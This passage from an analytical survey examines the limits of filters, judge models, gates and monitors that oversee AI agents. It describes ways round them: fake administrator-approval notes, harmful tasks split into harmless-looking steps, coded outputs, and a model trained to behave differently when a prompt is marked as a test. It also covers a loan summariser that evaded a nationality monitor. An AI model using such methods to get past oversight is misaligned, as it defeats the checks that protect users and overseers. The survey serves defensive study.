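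The assumption is also a strong one because it requires an acceptable command in every state. If a pedestrian steps out 10 metres in front of a car travelling at 20 metres per second, no command will stop the car in time. The rules would have to keep the car out of such situations, as the switching condition for a backup controller does, or "acceptable" could mean only the best command available. The module also gets its information about the state only from sensors, so it can brake too late on a wet road, as the monitor set for a dry road can.

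The defence against tampering also has a gap, because a signature shows that software is unchanged since it was signed, not that it is free of faults. The prototype runs on Linux, and an AI that knew every vulnerability in Linux might take control with a carefully crafted message, without altering any signed file. Wang and colleagues answer that the security chip protects the operating system, but it protects only against changes to the system's files, not against flaws that were there from the beginning. Replacing Linux with seL4 would make the argument much stronger.

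They also argue that even an infinitely intelligent AI would have to try every key to break the cryptography, which would take far longer than the Earth will exist. This is true only if no faster method exists, and nobody has proved that for the signature schemes they suggest. Anthropic and OpenAI have found weaknesses in some of the internet's cryptography, which is a reason not to take this assumption for granted.

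In the experiments, GPT-4o-mini had to find its way across small maps, and the module rejected any step that left the road and prompted the model for another. With the module, the success rate on 7-by-7 maps rose from 10 to 100 per cent. The researchers also tried to change a byte of the module and to reach the controls from another program, and Linux blocked both attempts. This shows that the ordinary protections work, but no capable attacker tried to defeat them.

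If its assumptions hold, the design is a sensible version of the reference monitor for machines with clear physical limits. Wang and colleagues do not assess whether the rules are adequate, which they leave to governments and experts. Traffic experts can express many rules for a car as limits on speed, angle and distance, but an assistant that writes to customers can do harm while staying within every limit of that kind.

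## Judging meaning, harm and intent

Ray's rule against emailing private information to strangers depends on a semantic predicate, a yes-or-no question about what content means. A pattern search can find card numbers and phone numbers, but it will miss "the tall man in accounts is off for chemotherapy again", which identifies one person to anybody who works there. Labels help only if somebody has marked the source of the private fact. If the user mentions a colleague's illness while asking for help with a letter, that fact has no label, so a person or a language model has to judge the text.

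Because of the same difficulty, the guarantee processor could not distinguish a repair from an attack, and no formal monitor could check roughly a quarter of the recordings used to test Tether.

### Can a filter recognise forbidden content?

Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues argue in *Position* (2024), a revised version of *LLM Censorship* (2023), that no filter can reliably enforce rules about the meaning of a text. They call these semantic rules, and distinguish them from syntactic rules, which concern a text's form, such as a ban on certain words. Language models write programs, and a rule against malware is a rule about what a program does. By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it breaks such a rule. Glukhov and colleagues concede that the theorem does not strictly cover real computers, whose memory is finite. A filter could also refuse every program it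 cannot analyse, but it would then block some harmless ones.

The second argument covers texts of limited length. Suppose a model can put its answers into any reversible code a user asks for, and the user can decode them. A coded answer has the same content as the original, so a rule based on meaning has to treat both alike. But for any harmless text and any forbidden one, some reversible code turns the forbidden text into the harmless one. A filter without access to the user's code must therefore permit every text or none.

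This is a valid worst case, but in the email example it requires the assistant and the stranger to share a code. They would then have a covert channel like those Lampson described. Limiting the number of possible messages works better against such a channel than trying to interpret the messages. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that attackers may never find or use the undecidable cases. They are more worried about codes and about requests split into harmless parts, because attackers could use both reliably.

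### Filters that are much faster than the model

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* without assuming that the user and model share a secret. Their main theorem is about input filters, which accept or reject a prompt before the model receives it. Companies usually make these filters much smaller than the model because a large filter would add cost and delay.

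The theorem assumes the following:

- If the model can take t steps, the filter can take fewer than about t<sup>ε</sup>, where ε is a fixed number between 0 and 1.
- The filter's designers can put questions to the model but cannot examine its weights.
- The filter has to accept nearly all ordinary prompts, and these are varied.
- Time-lock puzzles and one-way functions exist.

A time-lock puzzle is a message that its sender can lock quickly but that takes a long series of steps to open. Extra processors don't help much, because each step needs the result of the one before. A one-way function is easy to compute but hard to reverse. Most cryptographers believe both exist, but nobody has proved it.

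Under these assumptions, for any source of ordinary prompts there are a model and a source of harmful prompts such that the model responds harmfully, yet no filter of the permitted speed can tell the two kinds of prompt apart. The harmful meaning emerges only after more consecutive steps than the filter can take. Until then the filter has nothing to base a different decision on, so

Pr(accept a harmful prompt) ≈ Pr(accept an ordinary prompt)

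If it accepts 99 per cent of ordinary prompts, it also accepts about 99 per cent of these harmful ones.

The theorem shows that no fast filter is reliable for all possible models. Gluch's own lecture notes, *Lecture 18* (Gluch, Marinov and Fitzgerald, 2026), explain that the vulnerable model is specially constructed to do the extra work and act on what it finds. The theorem does not show that attackers can already get past the filter on any particular model. It also does not rule out a filter as powerful as the model, although people would then have to trust the filter, and if they could do that, they might as well use it in place of the model. *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (Quanta Magazine, 2025) therefore overstates the result by presenting it as applying to every filter and all future technology.

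Ball and colleagues also tested two small filters on 1,097 known jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get forbidden answers. About 34 per cent got past Llama Guard 2 and 79 per cent got past ShieldGemma. Disguising the prompts raised the share that got past Llama Guard 2 to between 66 and 88 per cent. The filters have only 8 billion and 2 billion parameters respectively, so the test is weak evidence of what a stronger filter could catch.

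A second theorem concerns output filters, which check the model's answers. A filter can fail even when it runs for longer than the model, if detecting the harm takes far longer still. Ball and colleagues give the example of a business plan that cuts costs by subtly excluding certain clients.

Glukhov and colleagues note that output filters are trivial to build when harm is easy to recognise. This exception covers the payments gate. A disguised prompt might get past every filter and cause the assistant to propose a transfer of 600 dollars to Anna, but the gate would still block it because it exceeds the 500-dollar limit, whatever the prompt meant. Glukhov and colleagues also recommend access control, which restricts the tools and data that untrusted inputs can reach.

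A gate can enforce the email rule in this way too. If it allows email only to approved recipients, regardless of the text, no private information reaches a stranger by email. But it blocks every first reply to a new customer, so a business that depends on such replies will want the gate to use a judge.

### How a judge's mistakes add up

Ray models the judge as a program that gives each proposed action a score. The gate blocks the action if the score reaches a threshold. The miss rate, β, is the share of violations the gate lets through, and the false-block rate is the share of permissible actions it blocks. Raising the threshold reduces false blocks but increases misses.

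With fixed information about an action, there is a lowest possible false-block rate for each miss rate. Ray uses the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result from statistics, to show that no committee of judges or wrapper can do better with the same information. More information can help. For example, a judge that knows how the recipient is connected to the person in the email may be able to distinguish cases that look identical from the text alone.

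Even a low miss rate becomes a problem over a long run. If the agent attempts H violations and the judge's misses are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − (1 − β)<sup>H</sup>, the same formula as for the inspectors who sampled a data centre's records:

| Miss rate | 10 attempted violations | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.6% | 63.4% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63.2% |
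| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |

This helped the inspectors, because they needed to catch only one false record, but the gate has to catch every violation. To keep the risk of missing any violation over 100 attempts below 5 per cent, the judge can miss only about one in 2,000.

If a checker misses 1 per cent of violations, an agent that attempts one at every step has a 63 per cent chance of getting at least one through in 100 steps. If only one step in 100 is a violation, on average, that chance falls to about 1 per cent. However, an attacker who controls the agent can make every step a violation and can repeat whatever worked before. False blocks also accumulate. If the checker wrongly blocks 5 per cent of permissible steps, a task with 20 such steps has a 64 per cent chance of being blocked at least once.

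### Tests of judges

People can choose the threshold by scoring a sample of known violations and making the gate strict enough to catch almost all of them. Ray shows that this can guarantee a chosen limit on the average risk if later violations resemble the sample, though the gate may have to block everything to meet that limit.

When 23 judges scored 132 short instructions from AgentDojo, 35 of them attackers' goals, every judge's threshold blocked every action at a risk limit of 5 per cent. This result reflects the size of the sample as much as the quality of the judges. Ray used half of the examples at a time to set the threshold, so each threshold was based on only 17 or 18 violations. The standard form of the method needs at least 19 to certify a 5 per cent limit, even for a judge that makes no mistakes. A more informative failure occurred at a limit of 10 per cent, where one judge,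 Gemma-2-9B, missed 1 per cent of violations but wrongly blocked 78 per cent of harmless instructions.

Attackers can also manipulate the judge. When Ray added a short false note saying that an administrator had approved the action, the share of violations missed rose by 20 to 60 percentage points for 8 of 11 judges. Another test used pairs of cases that differed only in whether the instruction came from the user or from a tool's output. A judge with 3 billion parameters rated the unauthorised case as riskier in 56 per cent of pairs, barely better than guessing, while one with 7 billion did so in 97 per cent. A gate that tracks labels can look up where the instruction came from, so it doesn't need a judge for this.

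Ray then put two judges in charge of gates on a working agent and ran 949 episodes under each condition:

| Judge | Successful attacks | Calls blocked | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45 | None | 25.4% |
| 7 billion parameters | 30 | 12% | 24.3% |
| 3 billion parameters | 4 | 78% | 18.0% |

The drop from 45 to 30 could be due to chance. The drop to 4 is too large to be due to chance, but a gate that blocks 78 per cent of calls would be hard to use in practice. The agent completed few tasks even without a gate, so a gate could reduce task completion more for a more capable agent.

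Blocking also changes what an agent does next. In a separate comparison of 389 matched tasks, 34 attacks succeeded only without the stricter gate, but 5 succeeded only with it. Ray proves that no analysis of a judge's scores and an ungated agent's runs can always predict how well a gate will work. Two agents can behave identically until the first block, after which one gives up and the other tries another violation. Recorded runs, like those used to test Tether, can't reveal this difference.

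### Harm spread over several steps

A judge can assess every step correctly and still miss harm that comes from the steps combined. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav, 2026) presents 253 harmful tasks, such as data theft and tampering with audit records, that an attacker can divide into ordinary office work. Three guard models, which are language models trained to flag unsafe text, rated about 97 per cent of the separate steps harmless.

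Six of the seven agents tested refused 88 to 96 per cent of the tasks when given each task whole, but only 6 to 17 per cent when given it in pieces. The share of tasks in which the attacker fully succeeded rose from at most 3 per cent to between 43 and 68 per cent. The researchers cleared the conversation after each piece, as if the requests came from different accounts, so the agents had no record of earlier requests.

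A monitor with access to the whole conversation does better. In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) tested monitors on split-up requests and prompt injections. They measured how often a monitor rated a harmful run higher than a harmless one, so guessing would score 50 per cent. A monitor that judged the intent of the conversation scored 96 per cent on split-up requests but only 52 per cent on injections. When the same model judged the agent's actions instead, it scored 95 and 99 per cent. It didn't matter much who had given the harmful instruction, because the agent still had to carry it out.

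Timing the alarm was harder. With false alarms limited to 10 per cent of harmless runs, monitors that checked actions raised their first alarm between the first harmful step and the completion of a split-up attack in only 33 to 50 per cent of cases. Most of the other alarms came too early, often during harmless preparations. This matters less for a gate, since an early block still prevents the attack. But the monitors also raised alarms in many conversations where the agent went on to refuse the harmful request. Pramod and colleagues expect worse results in real use, because one model wrote all the conversations in the benchmark and no attacker was adapting to the monitors.

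Simple checkers can handle harm that is split into smaller steps if the end result can be described exactly. The payments gate adds up ten small transfers as easily as it checks a large one, and a label stays attached to a secret through any number of copies. Neither method helps if the parts are combined outside the system. Glukhov and colleagues describe an attacker who collects harmless pieces of information from separate conversations, accounts or AI providers and then puts them together. No single gate receives all the pieces, and refusing every request for one would also turn away many people with ordinary reasons to ask.

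### Same actions, different aims

Two assistants might pay every bill correctly for a year, one because it aims to serve its user and the other because it is waiting for a higher spending limit. If their runs are identical, any checker that receives only the runs must give both the same verdict.

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, states this as a problem of inference. Let θ and θ′ be two hypotheses about a system's aims. A set of tests cannot separate them if

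P<sub>θ</sub>(D) = P<sub>θ′</sub>(D) for every set of observations D that the tests could produce

Santos-Grueiro shows that this can happen when tests are finite and the system can pick up cues that it is being tested. Good behaviour then narrows the possibilities only to systems that behave well under test, some of which may behave badly elsewhere. To demonstrate this, he trained a small Llama model to comply when a prompt was clearly marked as a test and to behave differently when an equivalent prompt had no such mark. The theorem depends on these conditions, and he does not claim that tests are useless or that this model intended to deceive.

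A gate avoids part of this problem because it stays in place after testing. If the second assistant eventually tries to empty the account, the gate still applies the 500-dollar cap. It cannot identify the assistant's aim in advance, but it doesn't need to for harms that the cap prevents.

Deception is harder to replace with a rule about actions, because its definition refers to beliefs and goals. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) is about strategic deception, in which a system tries to create a false belief in order to achieve something. Suppose an assistant tells its user that a payment went through when it did not. It may have intended to mislead, but it could also have written the same sentence because it misread the bank's reply, had learned to give reassuring answers, or treated the conversation as fiction.

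Smith and colleagues give the example of a model trained to summarise loan applications for a second model, which made the decisions. The training rewarded decisions that favoured certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the summaries. The model learned to describe applicants from the other countries more critically. The monitor did not detect this, but Smith and colleagues say it is unclear whether the model planned to conceal anything or had merely learned a habit of wording.

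Researchers can investigate such cases by changing what a model has been told about its audience and observing whether its behaviour changes. A gate cannot do this during a run because it has access only to that run, which is also why it could not enforce noninterference. Detectors that examine the model's internal workings may eventually help, but testing them still requires reliable examples of honesty and deception. These are difficult to obtain because, as *Did you lie?* (2026) notes, observers cannot always infer a model's beliefs from its behaviour. Without such examples, nobody can measure a deception judge's miss rate or use Ray's method to set its threshold. Smith and colleagues expect the current workarounds to be insufficient on their own, though they do not regard the problem as proved unsolvable.

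Long-term effects pose a different problem because a gate must decide before an action takes effect, while the damage from a bad business plan may take years to appear and depend on what many other people do. In the terms used by Basin and colleagues, the gate may be unable to prevent the event that completes the harm. It could have blocked earlier steps only if somebody had already known where they would lead.

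### Definitions of harm leave something out

A perfect judge would still need to know what counts as harm. Shafi Goldwasser, one of the people behind the filtering theorem, told Quanta Magazine that human values seem to be "a moving target". *A Case for Specialisation in Non-Human Entities* (2025) distinguishes two reasons why people cannot fully specify many tasks: the shortest exact description may be extremely long, and people may not know or agree on what they want.

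Young (2025), in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, tries to prove that something is always missing. Let O be the correct answer to whether an action is harmful and S the answer that a written specification gives. H(O) is the uncertainty about the correct answer, in bits, and I(O; S) is how much of that uncertainty the specification removes. Young's claim is that

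I(O; S) < H(O)

for any concept that is ambiguous or depends on context. Suppose half of all proposed actions are harmful, so H(O) is 1 bit, and the specification is wrong about 10 per cent of harmful and 10 per cent of harmless actions. It then supplies only about 0.53 bits.

The inequality proves less than it appears to, because Young has to assume that no specification of an outside concept like harm can be perfect. That assumption is plausible, but it is also most of what the theorem is meant to show. The difference between the inequality's two sides is exactly the uncertainty about the correct answer that remains once the specification is known. If a specification always gave the correct answer, the two sides would be equal, and information theory alone does not rule that out.

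*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves that, under certain conditions, an objective that is safe for an AI to pursue has to contain a prohibitive amount of information about what people want. One condition is that the values people place on different outcomes are independent, so knowing how they value one outcome doesn't help predict how they value any other. Real preferences have patterns, so a shorter description might capture many of them. Still, nobody has completely described what people want in even a fairly narrow field such as medicine.

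### Narrower rules that a gate can check

Young's proposal is to stop trying to define everything an AI should do, and to put physical limits on its speed, force and reach. A circuit breaker trips when the current is too high, whatever the reason for it. For software, people can similarly replace a question about meaning with a rule about something a checker can measure:

| What people want | A rule that a gate can check | What can still go wrong |
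|---|---|---|
| No private information goes to strangers | Email only approved recipients | An approved recipient misuses the information |
| The assistant does not deceive its user about payments | Attach the bank's own record to every payment report | A true report leaves out something important |
| Loan decisions ignore nationality | Remove the nationality field before the model receives the application | A name or address gives it away |
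| The assistant is not waiting to steal money | Keep the spending cap permanently | The assistant steals small amounts within the cap |
| A new business plan does no lasting damage | Try it on a few customers, and require approval to extend it | The damage appears after approval |

Each of these rules prevents some of the harm and is simple enough for people to understand exactly what it prevents, but the rules do not establish what people originally wanted. They work best where the remaining damage is small or reversible, as with the spending cap. They are much weaker for an AI whose main job is to advise or persuade, because the harm can lie entirely in words the rules have to allow.

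Such a rule is also safer if it lists what is allowed, as RockSalt's tables do, because a forgotten case then only blocks something harmless. But a permitted action can become harmful when circumstances change. For example, a customer may have added her husband to the list of approved recipients years ago. If she has since left him and moved to a secret address, the rule will still allow an email telling him where to send her post.
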